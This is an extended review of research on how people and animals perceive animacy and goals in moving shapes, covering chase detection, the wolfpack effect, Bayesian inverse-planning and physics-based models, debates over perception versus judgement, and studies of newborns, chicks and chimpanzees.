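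People have to search for a chase by looking through the objects on a screen a few at a time, whereas a red dot among green ones catches the eye. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* describes experiments that added more objects to the screen and measured how much longer people took. Each extra object slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed the search for objects of the same colour. People may still see the chase immediately, without reasoning, once they attend to the right pair. Researchers still know little about how people detect a chase. *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task* describes a recent attempt to compare a computer model of attention with people's speed and accuracy as the subtlety of the chase varied.

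### The wolfpack

In *The wolfpack effect* (2010), Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl showed people a moving disc among several arrowhead-shaped darts. The darts moved at random instead of chasing the disc, but each turned to keep pointing at it. People saw the darts as a pack hunting the disc.

The effect disappeared when the darts pointed at right angles to the disc, although they still turned in step with its movements. The darts also affected what people did. People were worse at finding or escaping a real chase when darts pointed at the potential victim. When they steered the disc themselves, they spent less time in parts of the screen where darts pointed at it, even though these darts were no more dangerous than the others. That behavior would be hard to explain if people were only speaking figuratively when they described shapes as purposeful.

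The effect also occurred with discs that had "eyes" instead of points. A plausible explanation is that the front of a dart, like a pair of eyes, suggests that the shape is attending to the disc. If so, the wolfpack combines the gaze cue with movement, and people see a hunt because the shapes seem to keep watching their prey. But the random movement does not help catch the disc, so the impression of a shared goal is wrong.

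*The Role of Synchronous Motion in Perceiving Agency in Inanimate Entities* examines another cue that might mislead people in a similar way: two objects moving in time with each other. In the first experiment, 78 people watched videos of discs, judged whether they were chasing, and rated their confidence. Synchrony made directed motion a more convincing sign of a chase. The second experiment asked another 78 people about purposeful interaction more generally, and synchrony and directed motion affected their answers separately.

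One reason may be that synchrony is useful evidence of a chase only in combination with direction. Two leaves in the same gust, or two birds in a flock, can move in time without one chasing the other. A pursuer changes course when its target does and also heads towards it. People asked the looser question of whether they see "purposeful interaction" could say yes on synchrony alone, because flocks and dances count as well as chases. However, the experiments relied on explicit judgements, and would be more persuasive if synchrony also changed how well people escaped from a wolf.

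### From a path to a goal

The results so far are a list of features: sudden turns, energy with no visible source, alignment, direct approach, facing and synchrony. Another approach starts from what an agent with a particular goal would do. If a person walks around a wall towards a bench, a viewer can infer that the person wants to reach the bench, because someone with that goal would walk that way and someone heading for a gate elsewhere would not. Researchers call this inverse planning because the viewer works backwards from an action to the plan behind it.

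The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the viewer thought the goal was beforehand. P(path | goal) is how likely something with that goal is to take this path. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the viewer works out the right-hand side for each possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

The model also needs a rule for how agents choose paths. A common assumption is that they prefer efficient ones but don't always manage it, an assumption that even infants seem to share in some form. One way to write it is:

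P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−β × extra cost)

The extra cost is how much longer the path is than the shortest route to the goal. The number β sets how strongly the agent prefers shorter paths. When β is 0 the agent has no preference, and as β grows it keeps closer to the shortest route. For each goal, the values must also be divided by their total over all possible paths, called the normaliser.

Imagine a dot on a grid that moves one square at a time and never diagonally. Goal A is four squares to the right and goal B is four squares up. The dot moves one square to the right. If its goal is A, it has three squares left and the trip takes four moves, the fewest possible. If its goal is B, it has five squares left and the trip takes six moves, two more than necessary.

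Suppose the two goals were equally likely at first, β is 1, and the normalisers are equal. Then A has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and B has a weight of exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, so the probability of A is 1 ÷ 1.135, or about 88%. After another step to the right, the waste for B rises to 4 and the probability of A rises to about 98%.

The answer also depends on what the viewer believed beforehand. If the viewer had thought B nine times as likely as A, the first step to the right would raise A to only 45%. The surroundings matter too. If a wall above the dot meant that the shortest route to B also started with a step to the right, that step would fit both goals equally well, and a viewer who started with equal odds should stay at 50%.

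Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested a model of this kind in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). People watched a shape move through a maze that contained several possible goals and walls that sometimes had gaps. The film stopped at various points, and people judged which goal the shape was heading for. The model's probabilities closely matched their answers, particularly in a version in which the shape could change goals. This version did better than a simple rule based only on the most recent movement, which suggests that people also considered the earlier path.

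### Planned or merely pushed

A viewer who asks which goal a shape has is already treating it as an agent. To explain why the viewer sees an agent at all, the model has to compare the hypothesis that the shape planned its path with the hypothesis that something pushed it. The probability of the path under the first hypothesis is an average over all the goals the shape might have, weighted by how likely each goal is. The probability under the second depends on what a push, friction and collisions would produce. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the path is with an agent than without one.

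For example, suppose a dot slides across an empty screen, then turns sharply and heads for a square. Suppose also that an agent would do this in 50 cases out of 100, but a pushed object in only 1, since nothing touched the dot when it turned. The likelihood ratio is then 50. If one moving dot in ten is an agent, the turn raises the odds that this dot is an agent from 1:9 to 50:9, which is a probability of about 85%. If there were a paddle where the dot turns, so that a pushed object would also make the turn in 50 cases out of 100, the ratio would fall to 1 and the probability would return to 10%.

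The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern matches Tremoulet and Feldman's results with paddles. It also shows why efficiency alone is weak evidence of agency. A ball rolling straight into a hole takes the shortest path, but so does anything pushed in that direction. An efficient path is good evidence of a plan only when physics alone would have sent the object somewhere else.

According to Scholl and Tremoulet (2000), *Perceptual causality and animacy*, vision works out the causal and social structure of a scene much as it works out the three-dimensional shapes in it. The visual system has to infer depth because the image on the retina is flat, and it has to infer a moving dot's goal because the dot's path doesn't contain one.

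### Adding physics to the model

The maze models treat movement as a series of steps on a grid, with no weight, force or collision. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) added these in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. They created 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. In each animation, two trapezoids of various sizes and strengths moved around a space with walls, circular objects and a landmark in each corner. Each trapezoid had a goal, such as taking a circle to a landmark or stopping the other from doing so. The two might help each other, ignore each other, compete for the same object, or try to stop each other.

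The SIMPLE model starts with a guess about each shape's goal and strength and how the two shapes relate to each other. To simulate what would happen if the guess were right, a planner chooses the shapes' actions, and a physics engine (a program that calculates forces and collisions) works out where everything ends up. The model then compares the simulated paths with the real ones, finds a stretch where they differ, and uses it to propose a better guess. After many rounds, it has a set of guesses with a probability for each.

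SIMPLE's likelihood rule also differs from the one in the grid example, which counts wasted steps. SIMPLE adds up the distance between the simulated and observed positions over time, and a guess becomes exponentially less likely as that total grows. Efficiency still matters, but only because the simulated planner is designed to act efficiently.

The researchers tested the model on 100 of the animations and asked 200 people to choose each shape's goal from a list and to say whether the pair were friendly, neutral or adversarial. People chose the right goal 78% of the time and the right relationship 89% of the time. The model's probabilities correlated with their answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, where 1 is a perfect match. Half the participants' answers correlated with the other half's at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relationships, so the model doesn't capture all the agreement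 between people.

None of the other models reached 0.6. A version of the model without the physics often detected that two shapes were ignoring each other, but it identified their goals in those scenes only 35% of the time. The comparison also included SocialGNN, a neural network trained on the animations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model from 2025. Newer general-purpose models might do better, so Gemini's result is weak evidence about the limits of such models.

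When two shapes competed for the same circle, they often both attached to it and pulled in opposite directions. SocialGNN classified this shared movement as cooperation and got the relationship wrong in every competitive scene. SIMPLE got it right 91% of the time, because two shapes with the same destination would not have moved so irregularly. It was less accurate at identifying the exact goals in these scenes, with 59% correct compared with 76% for people. In one case, a shape stole the circle from its rival, and the model classified this as an attempt to get in the rival's way.

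SIMPLE had an advantage over the other models because its simulator resembled the kind of program that produced the animations. Its assumptions about how shapes behave were therefore bound to be close to the truth. The researchers did check that the animations looked natural, and people rated the behaviour of the computer-controlled shapes almost exactly as humanlike as that of shapes steered by human players.

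A bigger limitation here is that SIMPLE always assigns a goal to both shapes, and the people in the experiment also had to choose a goal for each. The close fit is therefore evidence about how people decide what an agent wants once they see it as an agent. The experiment doesn't test whether they would see a trapezoid as an agent at all. Testing that would require displays where the right answer is sometimes that a shape has no goal.

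### Where cues and inference disagree

A list of cues and an inference model predict the same thing in many displays. For example, a sudden turn with no collision is a cue, and it also fits poorly with the hypothesis that something pushed the dot. Researchers need displays in which the movement stays the same but its best explanation changes to tell the two accounts apart.

The wall in the grid example is one such case. If people judge goals by heading alone, a step to the right should look like a step towards A with or without the wall. If they infer goals by considering how an agent would plan its route, adding the wall should leave them undecided. Baker and colleagues' results favour planning here. So do the tug-of-war results, in which a model that relied on synchrony wrongly classified the movement as cooperation, while people mostly saw the conflict. Researchers can always add "goes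 around an obstacle" or "pulls against another object" to the list of cues, but to choose each new cue they must first work out what an agent would do.

The findings on chasing favour the cue explanation over the inference one. When a wolf has a subtlety of 60°, chasing the sheep explains its path better than any other goal. A viewer who combined the evidence over several seconds should become more and more certain that the wolf is chasing, yet people miss it. People make the opposite error with the wolfpack display. The darts move randomly, so a plan to catch the disc can't explain their paths, but people still see a hunt. An inference model could account for this by treating the direction a shape faces as evidence of its goal, but it would also have to explain why people give that direction so much weight when the movement contradicts it.

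Differences between the tasks could explain these results. People looking for a chase must track many discs at once, while people judging goals have only one or two shapes to watch and time to think. Ying and colleagues accept that running many simulations is too slow to explain quick impressions, and suggest that people may often use simple shortcuts instead. They raise the possibility of a fast system that learns to give the same answers as slow simulation. It would be right about scenes like those it had learned from, but could make serious mistakes in unusual ones, such as a screen full of darts that all point at one disc and never approach it.

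If that is how people do it, they should rely more on heading and synchrony, and less on walls and weights, when they have less time. An experimenter could test this by showing the same tug-of-war for one second or ten and checking whether people who see it only briefly are more likely to call the two shapes friends.

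## Whether the impression is seen or judged

People who watch the wolfpack display get the impression of a hunt, although the darts move at random. They might see the hunt as directly as they see the darts' shape. Or they might see only darts that keep pointing at a disc and conclude, too quickly to notice, that the darts are hunting it.

The difference matters most when someone learns the truth. A person who hears voices and judges that someone is in the next room will drop the idea on finding that the radio is on. But visual illusions persist after the viewer learns the truth. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the fins at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. If people see agency in this way, learning that a thing is a machine could change their beliefs about it without making it look any less purposeful.

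### How closely the impression follows the display

Scholl and Gao treat strict dependence on small visual details as a hallmark of perception, and Phillips bases a definition of perception on this idea in *Seeing Seeing*. On his account, a perceptual process has the function of representing whatever caused the light that reaches the eye, and that light controls the result. Looking at a tree may prompt someone to think that its leaves will be gone in a month, but the tree does not control that thought, because the person can go on thinking it in bed at night.

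The impression of chasing depends on small details of the display. A change in the wolf's heading can hide a chase, and turning the darts by 90° ends the wolfpack effect. This sensitivity suggests that the impression is seen, but it is not conclusive, because judgements can also depend on small details. A tennis umpire's judgement, for example, may depend on a few millimetres.

Adaptation, which causes the motion aftereffect, is a more demanding test, because the aftereffect comes from watching movement and not from merely thinking about it. Phillips describes a similar result for eyes. After people had looked at a face whose gaze was 5 to 10 degrees off centre, they saw a second face with the same gaze as looking straight at them. This is good evidence that people see gaze direction.

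It is weaker evidence that people see that another being sees. For that, Phillips cites a task in which participants view a cartoon figure and two dots and report how many dots they themselves can see. They are slower and make more mistakes when the figure can see only one of the dots, even though its view is irrelevant. Phillips infers from this that people register what the figure sees without meaning to. However, the figure may simply draw attention to whatever lies in front of it, as an arrow would.

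### Darts that people try to ignore

In the original wolfpack experiments, people had good reason to watch the darts. Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2015), in *The automaticity of perceiving animacy*, made the darts irrelevant to the task. Forty people used a mouse to move a small disc over "food" dots, which appeared one at a time, ten per trial. Meanwhile, 13 darts and a circle moved at random, and the experimenters told participants to ignore them. The darts pointed at the participant's disc in eight trials, at right angles to it in another eight, and at the circle in the remaining eight.

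People took longer to collect the food when the darts pointed at their disc than in the other two conditions, which did not differ from each other. The difference was at most a few seconds across trials that lasted more than five minutes in total, and the overall comparison of the three conditions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new people. They found the same pattern, and this time the overall comparison was significant.

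It is not clear why people slowed down. If they had been steering around the darts, they would have taken longer routes, but they did not. The first group moved their disc more slowly when the darts pointed at it, which might resemble freezing in front of a threat. This difference was less reliable in the second group.

The two controls rule out several simple explanations. Darts that point at the circle are just as coordinated as darts that point at the disc, and darts at right angles to the disc turn just as much. But the darts pointed at the participant's own disc only in the wolfpack trials, and that may be enough to explain the effect. If darts draw attention as arrows do, 13 of them would keep drawing it back to the disc and away from the next piece of food. That would slow people down whether or not the darts looked alive.

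Van Buren and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely override the influence of shapes that seem animate. Their experiment shows that people could not fully ignore the darts, even when they knew the darts had no bearing on the score. But it did not test whether the darts still seem to be hunting when people know that they are not.

### Knowing better

Helton (2017), in *Visually Perceiving the Intentions of Others*, bases her argument on Heider and Simmel's film. Viewers know that triangles on a screen cannot intend anything, yet the smaller shapes still look as if they are fleeing. People struggle to describe the film in purely geometric terms even when an experimenter asks them to, and psychologists who have watched it countless times keep seeing the chase. Helton thinks that viewers are aware of this conflict as they watch, since otherwise they would not find the film surprising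 and funny. She concludes that at least some kinds of evidence cannot revise the impression, and that it is best explained as a visual illusion.

She takes seriously the rival explanation that the impression is a fast, automatic thought. Suppose five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and someone asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Most people immediately think of 100 minutes, although the answer is five. The wrong answer comes to mind without effort or any sense of having reasoned, just as the impression of fleeing does. So the speed and ease of the impression cannot show that it is perceptual.

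Helton replies that people can revise thoughts of this kind. She cites an experiment in which people who gave quick wrong answers tended to feel less sure of them. Those who felt less sure spent longer reconsidering when given the chance, and were more likely to change their answer. She argues that the impression of fleeing is not flexible in this way.

This comparison is not quite fair. People in the experiment give up an answer, but so do viewers of the film, in the sense that they do not go home believing that a disc was frightened. The disc still looks frightened to them, so the matching question is whether "100 minutes" still comes to mind after someone has worked out the problem. Helton accepts that intuitive wrong answers like this can persist. Part of her evidence that the impression never weakens is that viewers have not reported it weakening, but their silence is weak support unless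 someone asked them.

Hurried judgements can also resist knowledge. Westfall's *Perceiving Agency* cites a study in which biology professors who had to answer quickly tended to class moving artefacts as alive and plants as not alive. The professors knew which things are alive, so resistance to knowledge cannot by itself show that an impression is perceptual.

Beliefs may also affect how people attend to a moving object. In *Biological motion and animacy belief induce similar effects on involuntary shifts*, Chandler-Mather, Welsh and colleagues (2019) found that believing a dot was animate shifted attention in much the way that biological motion does, even though the dot did not move like a living thing. This suggests that beliefs and the processing of motion are not completely independent. It doesn't refute Helton, who claims only that some kinds of evidence leave the impression unchanged,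 and a shift of attention is not the same as a change in how the dot looks.

### Agents, or only shapes and motion

Westfall relies less on persistence than on the various ways detecting animals resembles detecting a colour. In one experiment he describes, people saw two natural scenes side by side and had to look towards the one with an animal in it. They could do this reliably in about 120 milliseconds. In another, people took 160 to 200 milliseconds to look at a diamond of a different colour from the rest. The contrast is less striking than it sounds, because 120 milliseconds is the earliest time at which eye movements favoured the animal, whereas the times for the diamonds are averages.

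Other experiments tested attention. In one, four objects bounced around a screen until one changed direction without hitting anything. People were then faster to notice when that object disappeared, or to recognise a shape that appeared inside it. In another, viewers spotted changes to the people and animals in a picture faster than changes to plants or artefacts.

Pictures of animals differ from pictures of furniture in outline and texture as well as in animacy, so people might be reacting to these simpler features. *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* avoids this problem by using pictures that look like one thing upright and another when rotated, such as a dog and a boot. People memorised five pictures, then said which one had changed. They were 3.7 percentage points more accurate when the change crossed the line between animate and inanimate, for instance when a rabbit became a boot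 rather than a dog. Simple features of the image cannot explain this, but memory might, since a person who remembers "three animals and two vehicles" will notice an extra boot.

Critics of the perceptual view can accept all these results and still deny that people see animacy. They can say that the visual system responds only to certain shapes and patterns of movement, such as several things pointing at once, and that viewers infer the rest. Westfall replies that a sudden turn, a pair of eyes and a row of darts facing the same way have little in common except that agents tend to produce them. An animal would benefit greatly from detecting predators, prey and its own kind, but not from tracking such a mixed collection of patterns for its own sake. He concludes that people represent the agents themselves.

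This reply assumes that what a mental state represents depends on what the state is for. Westfall acknowledges that not everyone accepts this assumption, though it is part of several leading theories of mental representation. The reply also leaves open how much of an agent people see. Helton thinks they see intentions. If a curious squirrel runs behind a jogger who hasn't noticed it, she is moving away from the squirrel but not fleeing it, because she does not intend to escape. Fleeing therefore involves an intention, and Helton argues that anyone who sees a shape as fleeing sees it as intending to get away.

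Westfall (2020) disagrees in *Other minds are neither seen nor inferred*. He argues that people do not perceive mental states, but that what they perceive often justifies attributing them immediately. This middle position fits the 1944 film well, since viewers may have seen a chase but surely worked out that two men were quarrelling over a woman.

### Evidence from the brain

A brain-scan study found activity both in visual areas and in areas for reasoning about people. In 2000, Castelli and colleagues used PET, which tracks blood flow, while people watched silent animations of two simple shapes resembling Heider and Simmel's. According to *Effect of Intentional Bias on Agency Attribution of Animated Motion*, the active areas included the occipital and fusiform gyri, which help to process what people see, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which is often active when people think about minds.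 The superior temporal sulcus (STS), a groove along the side of the brain, was also active. People who watch such a film are probably both seeing and interpreting, so this activity does not show which kind of area produces the impression.

Chasing displays allow a tighter comparison. Gao, Scholl and Gregory McCarthy made all the discs on a screen look equally alive by moving each as if under its own power, and suggested a goal by having one disc chase another. They linked the rear part of the right STS to detecting intention rather than animacy. In another study, the same area responded when people watched a film of a person walking into a room, sometimes passing behind a bookcase, and it appeared to be sensitive to how the movement related to the surroundings.

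In *Seeing goal-directedness*, Smortchkova discusses the STS as a possible basis for perceiving simple goal-directed actions. The STS may well play this role, but it could respond to goals because it helps people infer them rather than see them. The scans show that the brain distinguishes a goal from mere liveliness, which both sides of the debate would expect.

Brain damage can show what the impression requires. Heberlein and Adolphs (2004), in *Impaired spontaneous anthropomorphizing despite intact perception and social knowledge*, studied a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The amygdala helps process emotionally and socially important information. The patient described a film of moving shapes in entirely geometric terms.

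The patient's perception was otherwise intact, so seeing shapes move is not enough to produce the usual story. The patient also had the social knowledge needed to tell one, but lacked the tendency to use it spontaneously. On the perceptual view, the patient no longer saw the shapes as agents. But the result fits the rival view equally well if the amygdala prompts people to interpret the motion socially.

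*Anthropomorphizing without Social Cues Requires the Basolateral Amygdala* tried to separate two routes to anthropomorphizing in three people with damage to that part of the brain. One route starts from social cues, such as a face, and the other from a person's own knowledge, as when someone treats a machine as alive. The basolateral amygdala seems to matter when social cues are absent. That makes the 2004 result harder to interpret, because the movements of the shapes are supposed to be social cues. With so few patients, differences in the extent of their damage could also explain much of the findings.

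### Autistic viewers

According to Helton, autistic people lack the visual perception of intentions. The studies Westfall reviews have more mixed results. In one, autistic children were as good as other children at finding a shape made of short lines, but worse at recognising a moving body made of dots. In another, they were less likely to use words suited to living things when describing squares that crept like caterpillars. Yet that paper's title, "Unimpaired perception of social and physical causality, but impaired perception of animacy", indicates that the difficulty did not extend to every impression that motion gives.

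A third study asked children to pick out which of two objects was moving by itself and not because of gravity or a push. Autistic children took much longer to learn the task, but once trained they did as well as the others. That they could learn to identify self-propulsion suggests they can see it.

The results also depend on what researchers measure. A child who calls a creeping square a square may not see a caterpillar, or may see one but think the experimenter wants an accurate answer. The dot displays are less ambiguous because they have right answers, but recognising a body is different from recognising a goal. There is stronger evidence that autistic children differ in how readily they use some of these cues than that they lack the impression.

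### Viewers in different cultures

People don't have to learn from cartoons to treat moving shapes as characters. Helton cites a study by Clark Barrett and colleagues (2005) that compared Germans with the Shuar, who live by hunting and gardening and have seen very little animation. Both groups interpreted the movements as those of living things with intentions.

Participants in that study sorted the movements into categories. Their answers show that both groups could match a movement to an intention, but they do not show that either group would have thought of intentions unprompted. Even if both would have, agreement between cultures would not favour the view that the impression is seen rather than judged, because people everywhere have watched animals chase each other and could have learned to draw the same conclusion.

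The impression is also not quite universal among the viewers psychologists usually test. One of Heider and Simmel's students gave an almost entirely geometric description, although Helton writes that the only people who do not experience the impression are autistic or have amygdala damage. Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Chasing the supernatural* that people's perception of animacy from motion is related to their spiritual experiences. The impression could still be perceptual if it varies with a person's wider experience, since people differ in how strongly they see many illusions.

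### The impression and the belief

An impression can persist after a correction without the person still believing it. Westfall points out that someone who learns that the wind was blowing a leaf will accept that its lifelike appearance was an illusion.

The foraging times and the psychologists who still see a chase after many viewings are evidence about the impression, not evidence that people still believe the shapes have goals. It is harder to tell whether answers to questionnaires report an impression or a belief. Helton cites a study in which people reported that crude mechanical robots seemed able to plan and to control themselves. She assumes that these people knew the robots could do neither, so she treats their answers as reports of an impression that persisted despite that knowledge. But they may have been giving a sincere opinion, since a machine that chooses a route can be said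 to plan.

An experimenter could measure both the belief and the impression by telling half the players of a wolfpack game how the computer moves the darts. All the players would then say whether the darts were hunting them, and try to escape from the wolf that was actually chasing them. If the informed players answered correctly but still avoided places where the darts pointed at them, the impression would have persisted without the belief. If they stopped avoiding those places, the original effect would look much more like a judgement.

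## Newborn babies, newly hatched chicks and chimpanzees

Adults have spent years watching people and animals, so they could have learned which features go with having goals. Newborn babies have had only hours or days to learn, and researchers can hatch chicks in the dark so that the chicks have seen nothing. Chimpanzees have plenty of experience, but they can show whether a closely related species uses the same cues. Babies, chicks and chimpanzees can't say what they think, so researchers have to rely on what these subjects look at, approach or hit.

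### What newborns look at

In most experiments with newborns, researchers show two displays side by side and record how often the baby turns to each and how long it looks. If babies look longer at one, they can tell the two apart and something about that one holds their attention.

Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, used this method with 105 babies between 13 and 168 hours old. One display was a white head shape with three black squares, two in place of the eyes and one in place of the mouth. The other had the same arrangement of squares upside down. The babies looked longer at the upright pattern. When the researchers reversed the colours, putting white squares on a black head, the babies showed no significant preference. This counts against the simpler explanation that newborns prefer any object with more features in its upper half,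 because reversing the colours leaves the features where they were.

The preference returned when the researchers put a small black square, like a pupil, inside each white one. Twelve babies then turned to the upright pattern 17.3 times on average and to the inverted one 12.1 times. Photographs gave similar results. Fifteen of 16 babies looked longer at a woman's face when its features were the right way up, but only 9 of 15 did so with photographic negatives. Another 12 babies looked longer at a face lit from above than at the same face lit from below.

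Farroni and colleagues offer two explanations. Light from above leaves the eye sockets and mouth darker than the rest of the face, so dark patches on a lighter surface are a good sign of a face. Alternatively, babies may be drawn to eye contact, and eyes have the same contrast. One mechanism could help a baby find both a face at a distance and the eyes close up. Neither explanation requires the baby to work out where the eyes are pointing, whereas Baron-Cohen's Eye Direction Detector does.

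The preference for faces may begin before birth. *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns* (Hedrih, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers shone patterns of lights through the wall of the uterus. Fetuses turned their heads and eye lenses more towards face-like patterns than towards inverted ones. A fetus has never seen a face, so it can't have learned this preference from faces. But the lights were presumably bright spots on a darker ground, and Farroni's newborns showed no preference with that contrast, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

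Newborns also respond to eye direction. In *Eye contact detection in humans from birth*, Farroni, Csibra and colleagues (2002) showed 17 babies between 24 and 120 hours old a face that looked at them and a face that looked away. All 17 turned more often to the face with direct gaze, and all but two looked at it longer. A sideways gaze pushes the dark iris to one side of each eye, so the babies might have preferred symmetrical eyes. *Premises of social cognition* compared direct gaze with a "faraway" gaze instead of a sideways one, and newborns were sensitive to that difference too.

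Direct gaze may also help newborns remember a face. In *Cues for Early Social Skills*, babies saw a talking face and then saw it again beside a new one. When the speaker had looked at them, 10 of 12 babies looked longer at the familiar face. When the speaker had looked away, only 4 of 12 did, and the average looking times did not differ significantly.

Not every group of newborns prefers direct gaze. *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants* followed babies with a raised likelihood of autism. Most of those who preferred direct gaze at four months had not at birth, when they spent about 47% of their looking time on the face with direct gaze. Four-month-olds with a low likelihood of autism showed no preference in the same test, so the preference does not simply appear at birth and persist.

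### Newborns and movement

In *A predisposition for biological motion in the newborn baby*, Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008) showed two-day-old babies films of moving dots. In some films, the dots traced a walking hen. The babies preferred the hen to dots that did not move like an animal, and an upright hen to an upside-down one. According to National Geographic's *Newborn babies have a preference for the way living things move*, the babies spent about two-thirds of their looking time on the films of biological motion. They had presumably never seen a hen, though they had seen people move.

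The newborns may not have seen a body in the dots. *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* cites evidence that newborns look equally at an intact walker and a scrambled one, as they would if they had the "life detector" that Troje and Westhoff proposed.

A French laboratory found the opposite preference. When people draw a curve, their hands slow down on the tighter bends in a regular way. In *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*, Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) showed babies one dot that followed such a rule and another that broke it. The babies looked longer at the dot that broke it. They suggest that the unnatural movement violated the babies' expectations. That may be right, but either result can support the same theory if longer looking counts as attraction when the movement is natural and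 as surprise when it is unnatural. The safer conclusion is that newborns can tell the two kinds of movement apart.

The evidence on self-propulsion is more consistent but comes from fewer experiments. In *Visual cues of motion that trigger animacy perception at birth* (2017), newborns preferred an object that seemed to start moving by itself. The preference disappeared when the researchers removed that cue, although the babies could still tell the displays apart. In *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* (Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues, 2021), newborns preferred an object whose speed changed more than once to one that moved steadily, but speeding up or slowing down once was not enough to attract them.

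Researchers at the University of Padua took part in most of the experiments that found these preferences for movement, so more replications from elsewhere would be valuable. But replications with babies cannot settle whether the mechanisms behind the preferences depend on experience, because by the age of two days a baby has already watched people for many hours. Lunghi and Di Giorgio (2024) call this question the missing piece of the puzzle in their review, *I like the way you move*.

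### Chicks hatched in the dark

Researchers can't raise babies in darkness, but they can do this briefly with chicks, which see and walk well soon after hatching. If the eggs and the hatched chicks stay in the dark until the experiment, the display is the first thing a chick sees. The chick can't have learned by sight that things which move by themselves tend to be alive, though it might have learned something by touch or from its own movements.

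Soon after hatching, a chick learns the features of a conspicuous object, usually its mother, and then stays close to it. This is called imprinting, and it gives researchers a convenient way to see what a chick prefers. Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010), in *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, used it to test whether chicks distinguish an object that moves by itself from one that is pushed.

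Mascalzoni's doctoral thesis, *Origins of sensitivity to physical causality and animacy*, describes how researchers showed chicks a looping film of a red oval and a purple oval. One oval appeared to move by itself and the other because of an external force. About half the chicks saw the colours the other way round, so a preference for red could not explain the result. The researchers then put each chick in a runway with a screen at each end, each showing one of the ovals. In one version, the ovals appeared from behind one partition and vanished behind another, so the chick could not see what had set them moving, and any preference had to come from how they had moved in the film.

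The chicks that made a choice preferred the self-propelled object. The thesis reports that 189 of the 626 chicks made no choice, so its analysis covers only the other 437. Their preference is still good evidence that a vertebrate brain can be sensitive to self-propulsion before it has seen anything move.

Later experiments found that chicks respond to many of the features that make a single moving shape look alive to adults. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, these include changes of speed, gradual changes of path, and how an object's body lines up with its direction of travel. Smithsonian Magazine's *From birth, chicks move towards objects moving up* reports that chicks also approached a rising ball first and faster. Adults, too, more readily see rising dots as alive.

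Chicks respond to biological motion too. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) found that chicks approached dots that moved like a hen, but also dots that moved like a cat (*Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*). Vallortigara and Regolin found that chicks lined their bodies up with an upright walking hen but not with an upside-down one (*Gravity bias in the interpretation of biological motion by inexperienced chicks*). Miura and Matsushima described the original preference as weak and reported a stronger one after chicks had watched moving dots (*Visual exposure to point-light animation induces a predisposed preference to biological motion*). So chicks may need some visual experience before the preference shows fully.

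Chicks are also attracted to the still features of an animal. Lorenzi and Vallortigara (2021) describe experiments in which chicks preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one, but did not prefer the hen to a stuffed duck or even a polecat. The arrangement of the head and neck attracted them. Chicks also prefer simple face-like patterns, as human newborns do.

Some predictions about chicks' preferences have failed. Most animals keep the same end in front as they move, so researchers expected chicks to prefer an object that did this. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* found no such preference, and the females slightly preferred the object that kept switching which end was in front. The same procedure had worked in earlier experiments, so a faulty method is unlikely to explain the result. *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies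 between agents' motion* also describes conflicting results on speed, with chicks approaching faster objects in one experiment and slower objects in another. A theory that chicks simply prefer whatever is typical of animals would not have predicted these results.

Vallortigara points out in *Born Knowing* that chicks and human babies respond similarly, although their last common ancestor lived almost 300 million years ago. Both may have inherited an ancient mechanism, but birds and mammals could also have evolved similar ones separately, because the young of both need to find their parents quickly. The chick experiments show that such preferences can exist without visual learning, but not that human babies' preferences arise in the same way.

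### What a preference shows

Vallortigara and colleagues think a chick's preference for things that move like vertebrates directs it towards them, so that it can then learn what its own mother looks like. The preference needs only a brain that responds more strongly to some patterns than to others. A chick that approaches something moving like a walking cat has not recognised it as its mother or as a predator.

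In *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze*, Beier and Spelke (2012) attribute newborns' responses to faces and direct gaze to a mechanism below the cortex that draws attention to face-like things. The cortical mechanisms that affect how infants respond to eye contact develop considerably over the next four months. If this is right, a newborn can look longer at a pair of eyes without understanding that someone is looking at it.

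Looking times can't reveal why a baby prefers something. *Trajectory Discrimination and Peripersonal Space Perception in Newborns* found that babies looked longer at objects moving straight towards them. The researchers could not tell whether the babies found such objects attractive or threatening. A baby's preference for a self-starting object is just as ambiguous, and it doesn't show that the baby expects the object to want something. To test for that expectation, an experimenter has to give the object a goal and see what the baby expects it to do next, as researchers have done with older infants.

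### Chimpanzees that lost their prey

In an earlier experiment, six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo competed on a touchscreen with a virtual elephant and a virtual gorilla. When the virtual animals beat them to a reward, the chimpanzees called out, spat and banged on the picture of the winner. They had often lost virtual games before but had rarely reacted like this. Their opponents both moved by themselves and looked like animals, so it was unclear which feature had provoked the chimpanzees.

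In *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026) separated the two cues with the same six chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee touched a screen to walk through a virtual arena towards a pig or a boar, and received fruit if it got there first. The four competitors were a capuchin monkey, a rhesus macaque, a blue cube and a red pyramid. For each chimpanzee, one monkey and one shape moved while the other two stayed in place, and the researchers varied which ones moved.

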